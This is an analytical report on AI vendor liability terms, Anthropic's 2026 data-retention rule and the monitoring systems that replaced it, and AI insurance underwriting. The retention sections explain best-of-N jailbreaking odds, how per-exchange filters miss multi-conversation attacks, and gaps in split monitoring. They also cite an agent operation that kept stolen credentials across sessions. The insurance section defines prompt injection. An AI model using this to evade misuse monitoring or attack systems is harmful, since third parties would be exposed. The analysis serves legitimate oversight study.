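Business buyers are asking for more than refunds. According to Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, sophisticated buyers want performance-based warranties and liability tied to outcomes, and vendors are resisting some of these terms. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) lists audit rights among the clauses becoming standard, but describes accuracy warranties and liability for invented answers as still in dispute.

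### Paying for better terms or demanding them

Some buyers get better terms than the standard ones. Law Insider, which collects contracts, lists seven Microsoft agreements with the usual 12-month cap and two with a cap of 24 times a monthly amount, or roughly two years' fees. In Common Paper's data, 6.9% of software contracts in 2026 had a higher cap for particular kinds of claim, up from 4.1% a year earlier. The share with unlimited liability for some claims rose from 1.1% to 10.2%, but those claims tended to involve extreme cases, such as fraud and gross negligence, and would seldom include ordinary errors by AI agents.

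The best evidence that buyers pay for such terms comes from a publication by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Contracting around AI* says customers can choose more expensive enterprise options with higher liability caps. It does not say how much more these options cost, and the extra price can't be attributed to the cap alone, because enterprise plans usually include other things that large companies want, such as better support.

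Bargaining power probably matters as well. A vendor may accept a higher liability cap to win a customer that spends $30 million a year, and refuse the same request from one that spends $30,000. But the large customer may be paying for the higher cap indirectly by accepting a smaller discount. Signed contracts seldom show what each side gave up. To tell whether a customer got the higher cap through bargaining power or paid for it, a researcher would need the vendor's quotes to that customer with and without the higher cap.

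The National Law Review advises customers to ask for an indemnity against biased or inaccurate output and, if the vendor refuses, to use the refusal to negotiate for error detection or human review. A buyer that expects to bear most of the loss anyway may benefit more from a working safeguard than from a modest increase in the liability cap.

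## The dispute over 30-day data retention

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it ended zero data retention for both models. Under that arrangement, an AI vendor does not store certain business customers' prompts or the model's outputs. Anthropic instead required 30 days' storage, a safeguard that mostly protects people other than those customers. Less than three months later, it announced a system that lets customers store the data themselves. The episode is a rare test of whether companies will give something up for the safety of third parties.

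### Why Anthropic wanted the data

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against hacking and biological misuse. Fable is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* applied the 30-day retention rule to both on every platform that offered them, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Organisations could still use older models with zero retention, and nothing changed for consumers because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

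A filter that checks each exchange separately and keeps no records can miss an attack spread over many exchanges. One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 78% chance of at least one success. A filter without records would block most of the attempts but could not link them to the same user. A system with records could suspend the account after a dozen tries, when the attacker's chance of at least one success is only about 6%.

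Other attacks consist of requests that each look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an OpenAI manager's example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

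The argument for storing data is stronger than the argument for storing it for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic said detection takes "a meaningful period of time" but never argued that 30 days was the right period. A patient attacker could spread an attack over two months, which is longer than the data is kept.

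The monitoring mainly benefits the organisations that attackers would otherwise break into, most of which have no part in the sale. Customers also benefit if it detects a thief using their login or their own agent doing damage. But a law firm that trusted its staff and its passwords would have expected most of the benefit to go to other organisations.

### Who held back

The rule created extra work and legal risk for customers more than it raised their costs. A bank that lets a new vendor store sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Stored data can also leak, or a court can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that a court hearing the New York Times' copyright case made OpenAI keep conversations it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers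 with zero retention because it had never stored their data. Under Anthropic's June rule, a small group of approved reviewers could also read conversations that its systems flagged for potential serious harm.

Press reports name two organisations that held back from using Fable 5. The first is Microsoft. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that the company limited its employees' use of the model while its lawyers reviewed the retention rule. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that Microsoft feared staff would share confidential information with the model and told them to use Microsoft's own alternatives. Microsoft competes with Anthropic, so it had another reason to prefer its own tools. It still offered Fable 5 to its cloud customers and promoted the model's safeguards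 to them.

The second is the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

The evidence on regulated companies is broader but vaguer. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models, but does not name or count them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* is equally general, saying that many businesses declined to use Fable 5.

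Complaints on social media are weaker evidence. On the forum Hacker News, TomAnthony's post *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos* quoted Amazon's warning that retained data would leave its "data and security boundary", but Anthropic's help page said at the time that the data would stay in the customer's Amazon environment. The post received 413 points in about a day, but upvoting takes little effort, and the voters may never have bought anything from Anthropic.

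### The missing sales figures

No one has published an estimate of the sales lost because of the rule. Fable 5's sales record would be hard to interpret anyway, because the model was soon taken offline. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* explains that Anthropic could not practically screen out these users, so it switched both models off for everyone. JetStream's *AI Advisory* (2026) records that Fable 5 came back on 1 July with the retention rule unchanged.

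Price is another complication. Fable was expensive, and *Anthropic Allows Enterprise Customers Own Storage of AI Data* notes that some companies were moving to cheaper alternatives at the time. When Anthropic changed course in September, it said it was responding to feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards", but did not say how much each had mattered.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". This prediction deserves some weight because Anthropic could see what its customers were buying, but a company also earns some credit for its principles by saying that they cost it money.

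### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data retention. On 19 August it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said that some recent models had required customers to let the vendor keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations. It did not name Anthropic, but OpenAI was plainly using Anthropic's safeguard as a selling point for its own models.

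Under OpenAI's system, prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, and software checks for suspicious patterns across related exchanges. When it finds one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can act on that information, and a customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can share the underlying conversations. In a second version, OpenAI stores the data, but only the customer has the encryption keys.

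A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning something similar, as Sophia noted in a Reuters report. Anthropic had been working on it for months with more than 100 customers, so OpenAI's preview cannot have prompted the work, though it may have sped up the announcement.

Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities. They send alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

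| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Customer, or OpenAI in the second version | Customer, if it chooses to |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, if it chooses to |
| Who reviews alerts | Customer; OpenAI sees type and severity | Customer |
| Who pays | Presumably the customer, for its own storage | Customer pays its cloud provider; Anthropic charges nothing |

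Storing the data is cheap. Suppose a bank uses 10 billion tokens a month and pays $0.61 per million, the average that Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in October, for a monthly bill of $6,100. The text would fill about 40 gigabytes. At 3 cents per gigabyte, storing it would cost $1.20 a month, plus charges for reading and moving it.

Staff cost far more. According to Help Net Security, customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. If an analyst earning $160,000 a year spent a quarter of their time on alerts, the bank would pay $40,000 a year, more than half of what it paid for the model, though some of that work would protect the bank itself.

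Moving the data also changes who acts on a warning. A bank that learns a thief is using its login will want to stop the thief, but a company whose own employee is using Claude to break into a competitor may be slower to act. Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear how the software would connect activity across different customers' accounts. If an attacker used logins stolen from five companies, the evidence could be split among five separate stores, each of which looked fairly ordinary.

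*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the privacy promise "our employees can't see it" still allows the company's systems to see the data, because the software has to decrypt the data to scan it. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design when the two systems were announced.

### How far the rollout had got

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. According to Pogorelec, customers could use it on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft's Foundry still to come. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment. Alerts contain no prompts or outputs, so customers can send them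 to their usual security software without copying confidential text.

Access was still limited, and the request form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page states that submitting it does not guarantee access. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, still gave 30-day retention as the default and by then included Fable 5.2, released in November. In December, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* still said that organisations with zero retention had to switch storage on to use these models, unless they had been notified that they were eligible for an exemption.

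That exemption lets eligible customers use the Fable models with no data retention until the new system is ready for them. It mainly covers their internal business applications, and Anthropic's real-time filters still apply.

OpenAI had planned to begin its rollout in September. According to its developer documentation, *Your data*, OpenAI now offers zero retention with Private Safety Processing to customers that set up their own storage. But it reserves the right to make models ineligible for zero retention, so it could impose a rule like Anthropic's.

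### Refusal or acceptance

One reading is that buyers refused when Anthropic asked them to take on legal risk mainly to protect other people. Some held back, a rival offered easier terms, and Anthropic gave way. The exemption supports this reading, because in August Anthropic had called retention essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, but within weeks it was letting some customers do without it. It may have judged that these customers were unlikely to misuse the models, since the public can't use a bank's internal tools, but it still accepted less monitoring than it had said it needed.

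The other reading is that buyers accepted monitoring once it was compatible with their legal duties. Help Net Security argues that customers objected only to who would do the reviewing. Many must follow rules on who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and they already have staff cleared to read them. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," said Wells Fargo's security chief. If the law forbids a hospital to let a vendor's staff read patients' records, we can't infer from its refusal how much it would pay to protect strangers from hackers.

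Those legal duties protect outsiders too. The hospital was partly choosing between its patients' privacy and the security of people it would never meet. Patients can sue the hospital or go elsewhere, but someone attacked by another Claude user has no similar way to pressure the hospital.

The second reading fits the regulated companies better, because they agreed to store the data, let software scan it and handle the alerts themselves. It fits the ARC Prize Foundation less well, since it was guarding its test questions. Accepting the new system is only weak evidence of willingness to pay for third-party safety, because the system also protects customers from stolen logins and runaway agents, and customers could not get lasting access to Anthropic's best models without some form of monitoring.

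Most of the evidence for acceptance also comes from Anthropic and customers it chose to quote. The companies it consulted included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, but Help Net Security calls them a self-selected group of large buyers. A company that objected to any monitoring, or had already moved to OpenAI, probably wouldn't appear in Anthropic's announcement.

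Anthropic could use its own sales records to estimate how much the rule mattered. In September, customers eligible for the exemption regained zero retention. For customers who had never had it, the only changes were the new model and its price. Suppose Fable's share of spending on Claude then rose from 4% to 12% in the first group and from 12% to 14% in the second. The six-point difference between those increases would be a fair estimate of how much use the rule had been preventing.

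That would measure the demand for privacy. To measure the demand for third-party safety, Anthropic could offer the monitoring, without the alerts about stolen logins and runaway agents, as an option on its older models, which organisations can still use with zero retention. Any company that switched it on would be paying for storage and staff almost entirely to protect other people.

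## How insurers exclude, price and cover AI risk

Standard vendor contracts leave a business with most of the loss when its AI makes a mistake, so the business may turn to an insurer. An insurer can charge less for safer AI only if it knows it is covering AI, and many insurers don't know whether they are.

### Silent cover

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) uses "silent AI" for risks that a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes. For example, if an accounting firm's policy covers bad advice that costs a client money and doesn't mention AI, it may also pay when a chatbot gave the advice.

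Many kinds of policy could contain silent cover. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that directors' and officers' insurance may pay out when a company overstates what its AI can do. Cyber or property insurance may pay out when an AI failure halts a logistics platform.

The best-known estimate, from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), is that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* applies the figure to AI in general, but the report gives it only for agents.

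Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that critics point out AIUC gains if specialist AI cover grows. The 90% figure comes from Aon, an insurance broker. The report also quotes a warning that insurers "have no data" on their exposure to AI. If that is right, 90% can only be a rough estimate, but it is plausible because policies written specifically for AI are new and few.

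Trout and colleagues also suspect that insurers underrate the risk. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature" and the surveys covered different groups.

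Silent cover costs a policyholder nothing extra, and courts often interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. But the policyholder may not find out whether it is covered until after a loss, and perhaps not until it has sued the insurer.

Silent cover also doesn't reward safety. Suppose two accounting firms buy the same policy, and one uses a model that makes half as many mistakes. If the insurer never asks about AI, both firms pay the same $50,000 a year.

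### What the new exclusions remove

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard AI exclusions to commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, wrote the three exclusion forms. The table is based on Verisk's description in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

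| Form | Bodily injury and property damage | Personal and advertising injury |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Removed | Removed |
| CG 40 48 | Kept | Removed |
| CG 35 08 | Removed from cover for products and completed work | Not affected |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement in an advertisement. Cover for completed work protects a builder if, for example, a balcony they built collapses a year after the job.

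All three forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which requires only a loose connection. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), an insurance marketplace's head of research warns that using AI for one estimate or design decision could be enough to trigger the exclusion if that work contributes to a later claim. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the example of an error in an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer may refuse to pay even if the contractor's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing. In that case, although the review made the accident less likely, it would not preserve the cover.

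The definition of generative AI is also broad, covering any trained system with "the ability to create content or responses". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a miscalibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products. An insurer might call each pass a "response", while the manufacturer might argue that the system creates nothing. In July a lawyer told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet showed how courts would read the exclusions.

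However, CGL insurance never did much to cover purely financial losses. If the wholesaler's agent cancels thousands of orders and causes a $2 million loss, a CGL policy would probably pay nothing even without an exclusion, because nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. The wholesaler would need errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers financial harm to clients from a business's mistakes. That might pay the $500,000 the wholesaler owes its customers, but usually not its own lost profit.

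An exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley is a bigger threat to this kind of claim. Berkley introduced this "absolute" exclusion, as it calls it, in 2025 for E&O, directors' and officers', and fiduciary liability insurance. According to Insurance Journal, it removes cover for any use or development of AI, and even for failing to spot AI-made content from someone else.

These exclusions apply however safe the model is, so a business that switches to a model with half the error rate does not regain its cover.

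### How widely insurers use the exclusions

Insurers have to file new policy wording with state regulators. Trades Coverage, the marketplace in Rosanes' article on contractors, counted 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force.

Each record is a filing in one state, not a policy. An insurer that files one form in 49 states and the District of Columbia creates 50 records, so 2,369 records could represent as few as 48 nationwide filings. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on these records, although its headline refers to policies. A form in force may be attached to thousands of policies or to none. The article also names five large insurers that had filed exclusions by April: Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG.

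*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents, explains that insurers often file a form as a "back-pocket tool" that they may use only for customers who look especially risky. Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings between January and late April. About 40% of the filings were for umbrella and excess insurance, which pays once a customer's main policy reaches its limit.

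Regulators have rejected few of the filings. Big "I" reports that they had approved over 41% and rejected under 1%, while Trout and colleagues put approvals at over 80%. The two sources may have counted different sets of filings or treated pending ones differently.

Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers use them. The lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption, but also saw reasons for insurers to hold back. Nearly every business now uses AI, so a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell, and a rival could cover the risk for an additional charge.

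Brokers have objected too. The chief executive of Marsh, a large broker whose business clients would lose cover, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both commercial general liability (CGL) and errors and omissions (E&O) policies, and that most clients had not checked their policies.

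*Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. But the broker Willis found that professional liability insurers moved during 2025 towards either explicitly covering AI or excluding it completely.

### Policies that name AI as covered

Insurers call cover affirmative when the policy expressly includes the risk. Trout and colleagues describe two forms of affirmative cover for AI. The first is an addition to an existing policy, often with its own lower limit. Coalition and AXA XL, for example, have added AI wording to cyber insurance. The second is a separate policy written for AI.

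The main specialist products differ in what they pay for.

| Product | What it pays for | Main buyers | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | AI that performs below an agreed level | AI vendors and companies that use AI | Munich Re |
| Armilla | Claims over AI that performs worse than expected | Companies that build or use AI | Insurers at Lloyd's |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Companies that use it | Insurers at Lloyd's |
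| HSB | Liability claims over AI | Small businesses | HSB, which Munich Re owns |
| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | Companies that sell or use agents | Partner insurers |

Munich Re's product can cover a vendor's performance guarantee to its customers. Munich Re examines the system and its test results, then sets a price. If the vendor guarantees that its agent will process at least 99% of orders correctly and the agent manages only 97%, the vendor compensates its customers and Munich Re reimburses the vendor. A safer vendor should pay less for this cover.

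A guarantee of this kind covers frequent small failures better than rare large ones. An agent that handles 100,000 orders and makes one disastrous mistake is still right 99.999% of the time. The guarantee would pay nothing, and the customer would need liability cover instead.

Liability cover also gives insurers a reason to care about harm to some people who took no part in the sale, because it pays when a policyholder's agent harms a customer or a member of the public who then sues. Insurers have much less reason to care about harm for which no court would hold the policyholder responsible. Trout and colleagues also expect insurers to keep struggling to price the criminal misuse of AI.

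Published limits, the most a policy will pay, range from about $2 million to $50 million. The lower limit would just cover the wholesaler's loss. Trout and colleagues say the largest companies will want 10 to 100 times the upper limit, and they describe current products as expensive, hard to get and often narrow.

Prices are harder to compare than limits, because insurers usually quote for each customer separately. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, over 90% of business leaders wanted cover tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. The survey measured stated willingness to pay rather than actual purchases, and the payment would be for protection against losses, not for a safer model.

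Some customers can't easily buy back the cover that an exclusion removes. Rosanes reported in August that contractors could not buy replacement cover from an "admitted" insurer, one licensed by a state whose regulators oversee its policy forms. By contrast, separate cyber insurance was already on sale when ISO dealt with cyber risk in CGL policies. Munich Re's head of AI insurance, whose company would benefit, expects exclusions to create "repurchase demand".

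### Two clauses that decide who pays

Trout and colleagues recommend that AI insurance policies exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), outages and hidden defects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the enterprise market for these models, so a defect in one of their models could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

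This exclusion makes sense for an insurer that fears bankruptcy, but it would remove much of what a customer wants to insure. Suppose the wholesaler's agent cancelled orders. The insurer could refuse the claim if the model had misread an instruction, but might have to pay if the cause was that the wholesaler had given the agent the wrong permissions. Trout and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to tell the cause without detailed logs.

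The exclusion would also weaken the reward for choosing a safer model, because an insurer that does not pay for the model's own mistakes saves little when a customer switches to a model that makes fewer of them.

Another clause determines whether similar losses count as one claim or many. Consider again an airline chatbot that gives 10,000 passengers the same wrong answer, at a cost of C$650 each. Suppose the airline must pay the first C$10,000 of every claim. The insurer then pays nothing if each passenger is a separate claim, but C$6.49 million if all of them form one claim, provided the policy's limit is high enough. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should specify what links a group of AI errors, such as a single faulty dataset.

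### How an insurer judges an AI agent

Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to take on a risk, and at what price. For an AI agent, it begins with questions about the agent's job. Trout and colleagues would ask whether the agent deals with customers, how open-ended its work is, and whether it only recommends actions or also carries them out. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, similarly places agents on a scale of autonomy and delegated authority. An agent that trades shares can cost its owner far more than one that summarises documents, even if both run on the same model.

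The insurer then looks at the people and controls around the agent. It might ask who is responsible for AI risk and whether they can explain the main safeguards. It might also ask for records of past incidents and of how often staff override the agent.

Because questionnaires are unreliable, Trout and colleagues want insurers to use tests as well. They describe four kinds:

- Benchmarks give different models the same set of problems, which makes them easy to compare but says little about a particular use.
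- Performance evaluations measure how often the agent fails at the work it will actually do.
- Red teaming has testers attack the agent to find out how badly it can fail.
- Chaos testing introduces a fault, such as false data from one agent, to see whether it spreads to others.

The results feed into the price. Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula:

insurance premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

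Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The fourth term adjusts for the system's design and safeguards, and the fifth for the sector where it is used. Accumulation allows for the chance that many customers suffer losses together.

Suppose an agent performs 1,000,000 actions a year, one action in 2,500,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $90,000. The expected loss is $36,000 a year. The insurer makes no adjustment for the system, adds 20% because the agent works in finance and 10% for accumulation, and wants a 5% profit margin. The formula gives a premium of about $50,000. These numbers are invented, and a real insurer would also add its running costs.

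If better safeguards gave the agent a system factor of 0.9, the price would fall to about $45,000. If the insurer accepted that the agent was half as likely to cause a claim, the price would fall to about $25,000. A customer with a much safer agent could therefore save more by convincing the insurer's testers of the lower risk than by getting a standard discount.

Charging every customer the same premium can drive away those with the lowest risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) models a market in which customers with low-risk document agents subsidise those with riskier financial agents and then leave, so the insurer keeps the customers most likely to claim. This is Akerlof's lemons problem with the roles reversed, because the buyer knows more about the risk than the seller.

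### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

AIUC has gone furthest in tying insurance to tests of particular systems. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a company manages AI, whereas AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, also requires an AI agent to reach set scores. To limit hallucinations, for example, AIUC-1 calls for filters that check answers against source material and citations visible to users. The agent must then pass third-party tests.

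AIUC revises the standard every quarter, and the tests also run quarterly, which is much closer to the pace of new models than an annual questionnaire. A company therefore has to keep working to keep the certificate, which raises its cost. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, and they disclose this conflict when comparing AIUC-1 with other standards in the report.

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced the first insurance policy for voice agents based on AIUC-1. Companies use its agents for work such as customer support and sales. According to ElevenLabs, the agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Testers based the scenarios on real AI failures, including hallucinations and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

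The 5,835 ElevenLabs tests are a lot for an industry that relies on questionnaires, but not for a product with more than three million agents in use. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, there is about a 56% chance that it would not appear in 5,835 ordinary conversations. The tests were deliberately hostile, so they were more likely to expose a weakness than ordinary use. The company did not say how many tests its agents failed or how serious the failures were.

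Certification made ElevenLabs eligible for the cover. AIUC's chief executive said insurers were offering AI-specific policies "to those who earn it". The announcement does not name the insurer or give a limit, price or discount, so it is not evidence that better test results made the policy cheaper.

The arrangement may also help ElevenLabs sell to buyers, such as a bank, that would accept a voice agent only if it were insured. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* says the policy can cover agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. ElevenLabs tells customers that an agent built on its platform is up to 75% of the way to its own certificate, and that one customer finished the process in four weeks.

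Much of that reward would go to the company that built the agent, not to the developer of the language model inside it. AIUC-1 has no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models. A safer model could still help an agent pass the tests, and an agent builder might choose it for that reason.

### What a discount would be worth

Trout and colleagues recommend discounts for better safeguards, citing figures from other kinds of insurance. Nuclear insurers have varied their prices by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers commonly take up to 25% off for customers with excellent security. For AI, they say only that insurers "should aim for" similar differences, and they cite no AI insurer that already offers a discount in their chapter on pricing.

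Kalinich (2025), an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told a US Senate committee that insurance "incentivizes behavioral changes". That may be true, but Aon has a commercial interest in the claim, which includes no estimate of how much a buyer would save by using a safer model.

Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for AI models and $50,000 for insurance against their mistakes. The table shows how much the company would save with different discounts, using the cyber and nuclear figures as possible upper limits.

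| Discount on the insurance premium | Yearly saving | Saving as a share of the model bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | 0.5% |
| 25%, as in cyber insurance | $12,500 | 1.25% |
| 40%, as in nuclear insurance | $20,000 | 2% |
| 100%, or free insurance | $50,000 | 5% |

If a safer model cost a company 1% more than its rival, or $10,000 a year, a 10% discount on its insurance premium would cover half the difference. Even free insurance would not cover a 6% difference. The company might still have good reasons to pay more, such as avoiding losses its policy does not cover, but the discount alone would rarely decide which model it bought.

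An insurance discount can justify paying much more for a safer model when a business spends little on AI and a lot on liability insurance. Suppose a medical practice spends $20,000 a year on AI models and $400,000 on malpractice insurance. If its insurer took 5% off for using a safer diagnostic model, the practice would save $20,000, so it could double its AI spending to get that model and be no worse off.

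## Whether insurance rewards safer AI

Insurers have sometimes made dangerous technologies safer by charging careful customers less and refusing to cover reckless ones. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance, and some hope it will work for AI. For that to happen, companies would have to pay for the harm their AI does, which would lead them to buy insurance. Insurers would then have to measure how risky each company's AI is and charge safer companies less, and companies would have to invest in safety to get the lower price.

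### What each step needs

A company that never has to pay for harm has little to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on state policy, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. Businesses are held responsible for their own chatbots, as Air Canada was, but vendors' contracts leave model developers owing little for wrong answers. Accordingly, Trout and colleagues find that demand for AI cover is concentrated among technology vendors, investor-backed companies and professions such as law, finance and medicine.

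Insurers must also be able to tell a safe company from a dangerous one before anything goes wrong. An insurance educator quoted by Andrews could not confirm that a company's AI governance was yet a "standardized or decisive" factor in insurers' decisions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal", excluding it from cover instead of setting standards for it.

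Insurance can make a company less careful if the price ignores safety. Suppose a company's AI causes $100,000 of losses in an average year, and a $30,000 monitoring system would halve them. Without insurance, the company avoids $50,000 of losses by buying the system. With full insurance at a flat price, it saves nothing and has no financial reason to buy it. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard. If the insurer takes $50,000 off the price for installing the system, that only restores the incentive the company had without insurance.

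Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurance can reduce risk. One case is a company too poor to pay for the damage it might do. Suppose a start-up owns $20 million and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The average harm is $100,000 a year, but the start-up's own average loss is only $20,000, so it won't spend $30,000 on a safety system that halves the risk. An insurer covering the full $100 million would save $50,000 from the system and could pass on enough of that to pay for it. But the start-up won't choose to pay $100,000 for this insurance when its average loss without it is only $20,000.

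Trout thinks insurers could also correct for overconfident founders and the race for market share. Insurers could help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish a company whose product hurts them.

There is good evidence from medicine that people will change their behaviour for a discount. After malpractice insurance became more expensive in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential claims to find out what was killing patients. Insurers then cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved in those years, so the discounts account for only part of the fall.

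### Boilers and electrical goods

In the nineteenth century, steam boilers often exploded and killed people nearby. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sold insurance together with inspection. Its inspectors looked for faults such as corroded plates and stuck safety valves, and the company could refuse cover until the owner fixed them. The company is now called HSB and sells AI cover to small businesses.

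Fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity. UL wrote standards for electrical goods and tested products against them, and in practice its mark came to determine whether a product was insurable. In 1995 UL investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. It published a standard for the device the next year, and the US electrical code required the device from 1999. According to Trout and colleagues, home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though the device was presumably only one reason.

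Insurers could measure these risks because boilers and appliances fail in a few known ways. An inspector can fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure above its normal level and see whether it holds. An appliance that passes a laboratory test is much like the next thousand from the factory, and it stays the same for years. Explosions and fires are also hard to hide, so insurers had plenty of claims to learn from.

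AI agents have few of these advantages. An agent that fails may keep producing plausible but wrong answers, so nobody notices the loss. UL's investigation took four years to become a requirement, whereas AI developers replace their best models within months. UL also benefited from building codes that came to require certified products, so it is a better precedent for insurers creating standards than for insurers enforcing them alone.

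A fire-resistant roof also protects the neighbours, so a fire insurer that covers the whole street saves on their claims too. An insurer that covers hundreds of hospitals against hacking would likewise gain if AI models refused to help hackers. But giving the hospitals a discount wouldn't make hackers choose safer models.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which pays for hacks and data leaks, is the closest precedent for AI insurance because it also covers fast-changing software. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that cyber insurance did little to reduce customers' risk.

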